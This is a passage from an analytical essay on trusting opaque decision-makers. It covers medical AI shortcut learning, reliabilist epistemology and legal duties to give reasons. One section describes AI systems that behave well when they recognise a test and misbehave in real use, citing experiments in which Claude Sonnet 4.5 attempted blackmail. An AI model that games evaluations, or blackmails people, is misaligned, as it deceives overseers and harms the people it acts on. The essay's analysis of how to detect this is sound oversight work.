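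Caruana (2017) explains that pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often, because doctors considered pneumonia very dangerous for them and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. People with asthma also tended to seek help sooner. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, although nobody could see it there, and the researchers chose a simpler method for use on patients.

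Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die without it, while 10% of other patients die. A system that gives asthma patients a 5% risk will be accurate on past cases, because those patients received intensive care. But if a hospital sends asthma patients home because their predicted risk is low, 20% of them will die. The system's track record doesn't show what happens when the hospital uses its predictions to decide who gets intensive care.

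The same model can therefore be good for one purpose and dangerous for another. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes a later model with the same asthma pattern. It considers the model correct for insurers, who want to predict deaths under existing care, but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

### Right at one hospital and wrong at another

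The asthma pattern at least concerned the patients' health. Like the teacher who graded essays by length, a system can also get a good record by relying on a cue that has nothing to do with health. Training rewards a model for right answers however it gets them, so the model may learn to use such a cue. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

Imagine that hospital A X-rays most patients who have a certain lung disease with a portable machine that leaves a small mark on the image. A system learns to report the disease whenever it finds the mark. Hospital B uses its portable machine equally often for patients with and without the disease. Each hospital tests the system on 1,000 patients, half of whom have the disease.

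| Patients | System's answer | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, mark | Right | 475 | 250 |
| Disease, no mark | Wrong | 25 | 250 |
| No disease, mark | Wrong | 25 | 250 |
| No disease, no mark | Right | 475 | 250 |
| **Accuracy** | | **95%** | **50%** |

At hospital B, the system does no better than a coin toss. Testing more patients at hospital A would only give a more precise estimate of its accuracy there. Hospital A's results do contain a clue, because the system is wrong about all 50 patients in whom the mark and the disease don't go together. But someone has to suspect the mark before they will think of looking at those 50 separately.

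Systems trained early in the COVID-19 pandemic to detect the disease in chest X-rays had a similar problem. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee reported in 2021 that the systems relied partly on text markers and on how patients were positioned. They did very well on new images from the same sources and much worse on images from elsewhere. Images of infected and uninfected people had often come from different places, so anything that distinguished the places also predicted the disease.

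*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists other cues that can mislead medical systems, including the make of an MRI scanner, surgeons' marks on the skin, and chest drains, which are tubes that doctors insert to treat conditions such as a collapsed lung. A system that relies on drains will tend to find patients who already have a diagnosis and miss those who still need one. Other cues are so subtle that a radiologist looking through the images might not notice them.

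Shortcuts also raise the scores of recent models that answer medical questions about images. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model configurations on multiple-choice questions from six collections. The models averaged 62.6% with the image and all the text, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the answer options. Correct options were sometimes longer or more specific than the others. When the researchers removed this difference from 306 questions, accuracy fell by 6.6 points.

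Models that answer without the image aren't always using a shortcut, since a patient's history may be enough for a diagnosis. But 62.6% accuracy with scans is poor evidence that a model can read them if it gets 54.0% without them. Wang and colleagues put together 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts, on which accuracy without the image was 5.2%. That is lower than guessing would normally give, probably because they chose questions partly for how much they depend on the image. The low score shows that their test is harder, but it doesn't measure how much models rely on shortcuts in other tests.

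Researchers can also look for shortcuts inside a model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes checking a system that detects collapsed lungs. The researchers separated the system's activations into individual features and showed an AI agent the five training X-rays on which each feature was strongest. The agent scored each feature from 0 (clear evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (something obviously irrelevant, such as a medical device or the edge of the image). This method doesn't require anyone to guess the shortcut beforehand, but an agent that judges images may miss cues that are hard to see.

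### Old records and new conditions

Conditions can also change in one place over time. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, a reply to Durán and Jongsma, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) imagine a system that is quicker to diagnose severe cancer in people who live near a toxic factory. This is right at first, but five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears. The system keeps diagnosing as before, and some patients have surgery they don't need. Doctors may not notice, because a patient who survives an unnecessary operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would expose such overtreatment. They add that many AI systems, unlike aspirin, change how they work as they take in new data.

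The European rocket Ariane 5 destroyed itself about 37 seconds after its first launch in 1996. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) explains that its engineers had reused software from the earlier Ariane 4, where it had worked. The software converted a number representing horizontal velocity into a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. The number stayed below that limit on Ariane 4 but exceeded it on Ariane 5. More successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the problem.

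The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that one serious enough error is a reason to stop calling a system reliable, even if it hardly changes the error rate. Durán replies that this depends on what caused the error. If it doesn't recur when people run the system again under the same conditions, they may attribute it to bad luck. If it does, either the system is faulty or people had the wrong grounds for trusting it.

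He gives the example of a network that supposedly recognised criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95% accuracy. That score was the only reason to trust it, since its developers hadn't built in any explanation of what makes people commit crimes. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who teach a course on misleading uses of data, think the network had mostly learned to tell whether people were smiling.

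Durán's test helps people understand an error after it happens, but a track record offers little protection against rare disasters beforehand. To show with 95% confidence that a system causes a disaster less than once in a million cases, its developers would need about three million disaster-free cases.

### When a system recognises the test

For several years before 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to detect official emissions tests, then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The test results were accurate, and inspectors would have got the same results however often they repeated the tests.

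An AI system might behave in a similar way without anyone programming it to. Suppose it misbehaves in 5% of cases that it takes to be real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises 999 tests out of 1,000. It will fail to recognise about three of 3,000 tests, so the expected number of failures is 3 × 0.05, or 0.15. The chance of a perfect record is then

$$(1 - 0.001 \times 0.05)^{3000} \approx 86\%$$

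In real use, the system will misbehave in one case in twenty, 50 times the maximum rate that a perfect record seems to establish. The J-space experiments suggest that this danger is not purely theoretical. In them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail only after researchers suppressed its signs of recognising a test.

Testing at a second hospital can expose a shortcut, but it won't expose this problem if the system recognises the second test too. Researchers discovered the excess emissions by measuring them on the road. The equivalent for AI is to review a random sample of a system's real work, which helps only if someone can find out later whether the work was good. Reviewers also have to make sure the system can't detect which cases they will examine.

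### Should people use only models they can read?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand from the start, such as short lists of rules. She objects to explaining an opaque model with a second program, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it, and one that didn't would sometimes mislead people about how the model works.

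Rudin also denies that opaque models are generally more accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts such as a person's age. One of her examples is a set of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system with secret workings that American courts use.

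The pneumonia research gives her some support. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, reports that newer readable models appear to be as accurate as neural networks on healthcare problems. One of these models showed that patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease also seemed to have a lower risk, a problem researchers can correct by editing the model. But the rule-based system from the 1990s was readable too, and its rules had revealed only the asthma problem.

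Durán and Jongsma reply that insisting on readable models might defeat the purpose of using AI. They also argue that a program built to explain an opaque model can be just as opaque. This is a good objection to such programs, but Rudin rejects them too, so it doesn't count against her proposal.

If a readable model is less accurate, the choice depends partly on how likely the opaque one is to have a hidden flaw. Suppose the opaque model is right 95% of the time and the readable one 93%. Over 10,000 patients, the opaque model makes 500 mistakes and the readable one 700. If the opaque model relies on a shortcut and falls to 50% when the hospital buys new scanners, it makes 5,000. The expected numbers of mistakes are equal when the chance $q$ of such a failure satisfies

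$$500 + 4{,}500\,q = 700, \quad \text{so} \quad q \approx 4.4\%$$

Above that risk of failure, the readable model is better on average. The calculation assumes that the readable model keeps its accuracy and that nobody notices the opaque one failing until it has handled all 10,000 patients. A hospital that checks its results every week would notice much earlier, so it could reasonably accept a higher risk of failure.

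Readability also helps only if the reader knows enough to recognise a mistake. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, but they would have had no such knowledge to judge a rule about sex differences in the retina. Rudin's alternative also isn't available for many tasks that language models now do, because nobody has built a readable model that works nearly as well.

Some critics call it a "lethal prejudice" to prefer a readable system over a more accurate one, since patients may die from the readable system's extra mistakes. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer readable systems, and a more accurate system does no good if they won't use it. Véliz and colleagues worry instead that people trust automated advice too readily, and suggest that doctors who can retrace a recommendation may be less likely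 to accept it without thinking.

### Do people hold AI to a stricter standard than each other?

Nobody can inspect the steps in a doctor's head. According to Durán and Jongsma, John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that AI should not be held to a higher standard of transparency than people. A doctor explains a diagnosis by giving reasons, not by describing neurons, and psychologists have found that such reasons can be wrong about what produced a judgment. If people accept these reasons from a doctor, it seems unfair to demand a full account of the process from a machine.

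Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that some situations justify a higher standard for algorithms, and they discussed automated transport in particular. In support of their view, a good record is weaker evidence of skill in a machine than in a person, because a machine may have earned it by looking for a scanner's mark, which a radiologist is very unlikely to do. A flaw in a system that a thousand hospitals use can also harm patients in all of them at once, whereas a doctor's bad habit harms only that doctor's patients.

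These differences justify testing AI systems more widely than people, but they don't show that a system's steps must be readable. Zerilli and colleagues are right that people rarely give each other a readable account of their own steps. Still, if developers can detect that a model is using a shortcut by examining its activations, they shouldn't refuse to do so just because nobody can examine a doctor's reasoning that way.

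We may even ask people for less evidence of accuracy than we ask of AI systems. A hospital might reasonably ask for results on 3,000 cases with known answers before it uses an AI system to read scans. It has as much reason to ask its radiologists for such results, but it is much less likely to do so.

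## Does trust require reasons that the reasoner can give?

A hospital that relies on a scan-reading system because of its past results has a reason for its trust, even though the system can't give reasons for its readings. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a reason like the hospital's is enough or whether the reasoner must have reasons too. Lawyers have a related dispute about whether people who make decisions about others owe them an explanation, however good the decisions are.

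### Justified without being able to say why

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, began with bad ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking, confused reasoning and "mere hunch or guesswork". He argued that these all often produce false beliefs, while sight, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true ones. He therefore proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, a view called reliabilism. The process doesn't have to be perfect, and some beliefs are more justified than others. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is more justified in believing it is one than someone who glimpses it in the distance.

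On this theory, people can have justified beliefs that they can't defend. For example, they may have learned something from excellent evidence that they have since forgotten. Goldman also thinks that seeing a simple logical truth takes mental operations that people can't observe, and he compares these to the operations of savants who can't report how they calculate.

Goldman counts hunches among the bad processes, even though his theory readily allows for beliefs that people cannot explain. But how reliable a hunch is depends on which other hunches it is grouped with. Suppose people's hunches about paintings are right 55% of the time, an experienced dealer's are right 85% of the time, and the same dealer's are right only 60% of the time in poor light. All three figures apply to a judgment the dealer makes in poor light. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the generality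 problem. Goldman recognised it but could not say exactly how broadly to define a process. Kahneman and Klein's advice to judge people's skill task by task favours narrow definitions, but a narrow definition leaves fewer past cases from which to estimate reliability.

Goldman also saw that a reliable process is sometimes not enough to justify a belief. In his example, Jones's parents tell him that he had amnesia when he was seven and that his memories of that age are false. They are lying, and his memories are accurate, but he ignores his parents despite having strong reason to believe them. Goldman thought that Jones's beliefs about that year are not justified. He added that a belief is not justified if the person would have given it up after properly using another reliable process available to them, such as weighing evidence they already have. So a radiologist who has seen records showing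 that her hunches are usually wrong can't ignore those records, even if today's hunch comes from a reliable part of her skill.

### Norman and Mr Truetemp

In *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980), the philosopher Laurence BonJour attacked theories like Goldman's with stories about clairvoyants. One of them, Samantha, believes that the President is in New York, despite good evidence that he is in Washington. The evidence is false, and her clairvoyance is reliable. Goldman's extra condition already implies that her belief is unjustified, because she ignores her evidence just as Jones does.

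BonJour designed another clairvoyant, Norman, to get round that condition. Norman's power is completely reliable in the circumstances, but he has no evidence for or against having it. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York, correctly but again without evidence either way. BonJour thought Norman was still being irrational, because as far as Norman could tell, it would be pure luck if his belief were true. Suppose Norman also believes, on good ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago. BonJour argued that if Norman had to bet his life on one of the two beliefs, it would be more reasonable to bet on the one about the Attorney General.

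Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp, whose story Nagel (2012) quotes in *Knowledge and Reliability*, is a similar case. A surgeon has secretly put a device in Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and makes him think of the correct figure. He is slightly puzzled that he keeps thinking about the temperature, but he accepts these thoughts and never looks at a thermometer. He thinks it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer says Truetemp surely doesn't know this.

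These stories give less reason to distrust ordinary experts than they seem to. Anand often couldn't say why a move was right, but he had years of results showing that his moves were good. Norman and Truetemp have neither reasons for their answers nor any evidence that they are reliable. Truetemp could get that evidence by comparing his thoughts with a thermometer for a week, without learning anything about the device. BonJour and Lehrer give us grounds to think that people need some evidence of their own reliability, but not that they need to know the steps in their reasoning.

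### Replies from the reliabilists

Goldman agreed that Norman and Truetemp don't seem to have knowledge, but he thought this impression was misleading. He suggested that people judge a belief by comparing it with familiar examples of good and bad thinking, such as seeing something clearly or believing what they wish were true. On his account, people reject Truetemp's thoughts because they resemble none of the good examples, even though reliability is what matters. Nagel objects that Truetemp's thoughts don't closely resemble the bad examples either, so people should be undecided about him.

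Nagel replies that Truetemp, as readers naturally imagine him, is not reliable. The device puts an accurate thought into his head, but accepting that thought is a separate step. When someone asks what you had for breakfast, you normally answer without considering where the memory came from. If the police asked after a fatal poisoning, you would think carefully about whether you were remembering today's breakfast or yesterday's. Such checking is reliable only if you have something to check the memory against. Truetemp notices that his thoughts are odd and accepts them anyway, for no reason, which generally leads to mistakes. If that is how he forms his beliefs, a reliabilist can agree with Lehrer that they are not justified.

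Lehrer's defenders can answer that the device also makes Truetemp accept the thoughts, but only those about the temperature, so he never goes wrong. This brings back the generality problem, because what he does can be described either as accepting odd thoughts for no reason, which is unreliable, or as accepting the thoughts this device produces, which is perfectly reliable. Nagel thinks people find it hard to judge the story intuitively when they read it the second way.

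There are other reasons not to rely too heavily on the Truetemp story. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, found that people who had just read about a clear case of knowledge were less willing to say that Truetemp knows the temperature. James Beebe, in *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties*, draws on studies of people who had gained new senses to argue that the story leaves out so much that readers make false assumptions about Truetemp's situation.

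Ernest Sosa tried to accommodate both sides by distinguishing two grades of knowledge. People have animal knowledge when their own competence leads them to a true belief, and reflective knowledge when they also have a sound view of that competence. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Reflective Knowledge*, Sosa thinks something is missing if a person has animal knowledge but, when asked whether they know, can only answer "Maybe I do and maybe I don't". Truetemp may have animal knowledge of the temperature, but he has no reflective knowledge of it.

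Perrine's *Against Kornblith Against Reflective Knowledge* describes Hilary Kornblith's two main objections to Sosa, that reflective knowledge is not better than animal knowledge and that the two are not really different kinds. Perrine rejects both, as do Carter and McKenna in *Sosa versus Kornblith on Grades of Knowledge*. Kornblith is right that reflecting on one's own thinking is a mental process that can go wrong like any other. If Truetemp looked inward and decided that he must have a gift, his temperature beliefs would be no better supported than before. But a person who has checked how often their hunches were right knows when to act on one and when to ask someone else, and that is useful whether or not it counts as a separate kind of knowledge.

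### Brandom and the chick sexer

In 1998 Robert Brandom accepted much of Goldman's theory but argued that reliabilists had drawn the wrong lesson from it. His example was the chick sexer of philosophical legend, who sorts chicks correctly with no idea how, although real chick sexers can say more about how they do it. Brandom agreed that such a person can know that a chick is male without having any reason to offer. But an observer who calls the sexer reliable is treating the sexer's word that a chick is male as a good reason to conclude that it is.

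He also imagined an archaeologist who can tell Toltec from Aztec pottery at a glance but can't point to any feature that distinguishes them. She distrusts her first impressions and always confirms them with a microscope and chemical tests before she publishes. Her colleagues have noticed over the years that these impressions are nearly always right, so they have good reason to rely on one before she does.

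| Case | Can the person explain the answer? | Does the person have evidence of being reliable? | Does anyone else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anand in 1991 | Often not | Yes | Yes |
| The legendary chick sexer, if a hatchery counts mistakes | No | Only if the hatchery shares the count | Yes |
| The archaeologist | No | Not yet | Yes |
| Norman | No | No | No |

This may explain why Norman's case is so confusing. Nobody in the story has evidence that he is reliable, but BonJour tells his readers that he is. They know something Norman doesn't, so they may feel both that his belief is a good one and that he shouldn't hold it.

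Brandom's argument settles most of the question for an observer. A hatchery doesn't need the sexer's reasons if it has counted the mistakes, and someone who uses an AI system doesn't need the system's reasons if its record is good enough for the purpose. But the observer still needs evidence. Nobody has checked Norman's record, so nobody in his world has grounds to trust him. The observer's evidence also has all the weaknesses of a track record, including the danger that conditions will change.

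People find it harder to decide whether to trust themselves, because they feel the hunch directly and may mistake its force for evidence. Kahneman felt sure about his officer candidates even though the results showed that he shouldn't have. The archaeologist made the opposite mistake, which did less harm. Both would have done better to look at their own record as an outsider would. A fire commander can't review his record while deciding whether to leave a burning building, but he can do it beforehand so that he knows which of his feelings to act on.

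Brandom also claimed that a whole community could not do without reasons. He thought that only creatures that can use some claims as reasons for others have beliefs at all. On his view, a parrot that squawks "red" whenever it sees something red doesn't believe that anything is red, because it doesn't understand what follows from this, such as that the thing is coloured. Goldman thinks that animals and young children can have justified beliefs without ever considering where those beliefs came from. Someone who wants to rely on an answer doesn't have to choose between these views, because people have good reason to trust a thermometer even though it has no beliefs.

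Observers can't give reasons for everything either. The hatchery manager who counts mistakes relies on eyesight, memory and arithmetic, and can't show that all of these are reliable without using at least some of them. Someone with a particular doubt can reasonably ask for a reason, but nobody could give a reason for every reason.

### A judge who waited for his hunch

Deciding a lawsuit differs from sorting chicks at a hatchery because the losing side has a use for an explanation. In *The Judgment Intuitive*, Joseph Hutcheson (1929), a federal judge in Texas, defended deciding cases by intuition. He recalls that as a young lawyer he heard a respected judge say that he would brood over a difficult case and wait for his hunch. Hutcheson took this for a bad joke, but after eleven years as a judge he admitted that he did the same. He decided plain cases more or less by rule of thumb. In difficult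 ones, he studied all the material, thought about it, and waited for a feeling that one side was right.

He thought he had no better method for some cases. When two ships collided, each crew would swear that the other was to blame, and he had learned that clever liars often make the best witnesses. He therefore replayed the collision in his mind, placing everyone where they had testified they were, until he had a hunch that made the events fit together. In patent cases, he had to decide whether a device was a real invention or a small mechanical improvement. He believed that no objective test could settle this, and that a true invention would produce "an answering flash" in the judge's mind.

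The hunch about the ships is easier to defend, because the judge can check it against the testimony, much as people can check whether a word fits all three clues in a puzzle. A judge has no such check on the flash of recognition in a patent case. Judges also seldom find out whether they were right about what happened, so they lack the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition. Berger (2013) observes in *A Revised View of the Judicial Hunch* that recognising a stored pattern can mislead a judge or reveal a solution that others would miss. Hutcheson gives good evidence that judges use hunches, but very little evidence that those hunches are right.

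He distinguished the decision from its "apologia", the written opinion that defends it, but did not suggest that judges should stop giving reasons. He said that a judge "must at least appear reasonable". In one patent case he followed his hunch that the device was an invention, then wrote an opinion to support it, and both sides accepted the result.

Many legal systems require courts to give reasons. In *Hadjianastassiou v. Greece* (1992), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an air force officer convicted of disclosing military secrets. He had to appeal within five days, before he could read the full judgment, and a higher court rejected his appeal as too vague. The human rights court ruled that this was unfair, because courts must state their grounds clearly enough for people to use their right of appeal. But juries in many countries give no reasons, and in *Taxquet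 v. Belgium* (2010) the same court accepted this in principle, as long as other safeguards let the accused understand the verdict.

### Explanations for a refused phone contract

An accurate decision-maker may still owe people reasons. Suppose a credit-scoring company rejects 1,000 people and is right about 95% of them. The other 50 would have paid their bills. The company can't tell which 50 they are, but some of them could spot the mistake if they knew what had counted against them. One might see a debt that belongs to somebody with the same name. The company's record is a good reason for a lender to use its scores, but it doesn't help any of these people correct a mistake.

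Some people also think that those with power over others owe them an explanation of how they use it, even if a mistake is unlikely. This argument is about fair treatment, so accuracy alone can't answer it. How much explanation they owe may still depend on the stakes, since a prison sentence surely calls for more than a rejected phone contract.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a dispute over a phone contract in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. According to the CJEU's summary, an Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet failed to provide this information, but another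 court then had to work out what the firm must do.

The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer could understand how it had used her personal data and challenge the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The firm might meet the requirement by telling her how the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. According to Data Protection Hub's summary of *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22*, the firm doesn't have to disclose the algorithm. If it says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

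That right concerns automated decisions. It can also apply when another company makes the final choice, if that company "draws strongly" on the score, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains when discussing an earlier CJEU ruling. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, because it covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. According to Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the systems listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III, including those used in hiring and education. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and they must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental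 rights.

It is now less clear when people can start using this right. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed part of the timetable. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* reports that 2 August 2026 remains the general starting date for the Act. But according to DLA Piper, the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III now apply only from 2 December 2027. A rejected job applicant could argue today that Article 86 is already in force, and the employer could reply that the rules for the systems it refers to are not. The right will be much easier to rely on after 2 December 2027.

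### If the reasons are rationalisations

Hutcheson's account suggests an objection to all these duties. A law that requires explanations may produce only plausible ones that don't give the real reasons for a decision. If a judge decides by hunch and then looks for a rule to fit, the rule doesn't tell the losing side why they lost. Hutcheson knew judges who decided well but whose decisions higher courts rarely upheld for the reasons the judges had given. People also confabulate reasons for their choices, and language models can produce plausible reasons for almost any answer.

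The objection is right about what such reasons reveal, but people can still contest them. If a lender says it refused someone because of three missed payments, that person can produce bank statements showing that they paid on time. This challenge can succeed even if the missed payments weren't the real cause, as long as the lender has to reconsider when its stated reason turns out to be false. Otherwise, the lender could think of another reason.

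American courts apply a rule of this kind to government agencies. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to uphold a decision by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, because the agency's stated grounds were wrong and the court would not supply better ones. The agency reconsidered, reached the same result for different reasons, and won in 1947. The people affected still lost, but they had made the agency defend its decision on grounds a court could accept.

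Reasons can also bind later decisions. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in 1995 that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports, so people who give one commit themselves to treating similar cases the same way. Suppose the lender has 400 applicants with three missed payments, half of them born abroad. It refuses 180 of the 200 born abroad, but only 60 of the other 200. Missed payments can't explain why it refused 90% of one group and 30% of the other. The stated reason may have been a rationalisation, but investigators can check the lender's decisions against it. To do so they need access to the other cases, because an applicant who has only their own letter can't see the pattern.

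Having to write reasons may stop some bad decisions before anyone contests them. Hutcheson thought that a judge who couldn't find a legal category to support a hunch would feel uncomfortable, and American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write". This check works less well for skilled writers, who can argue either side, and it may hardly work at all for someone who asks a language model to draft the reasons.

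A company can, however, test its explanation of an automated decision by running the system again, which nobody can do with a judge's opinion. If the company tells a customer that one fewer missed payment would have changed the result, it can remove one from the customer's record and see whether the result changes.
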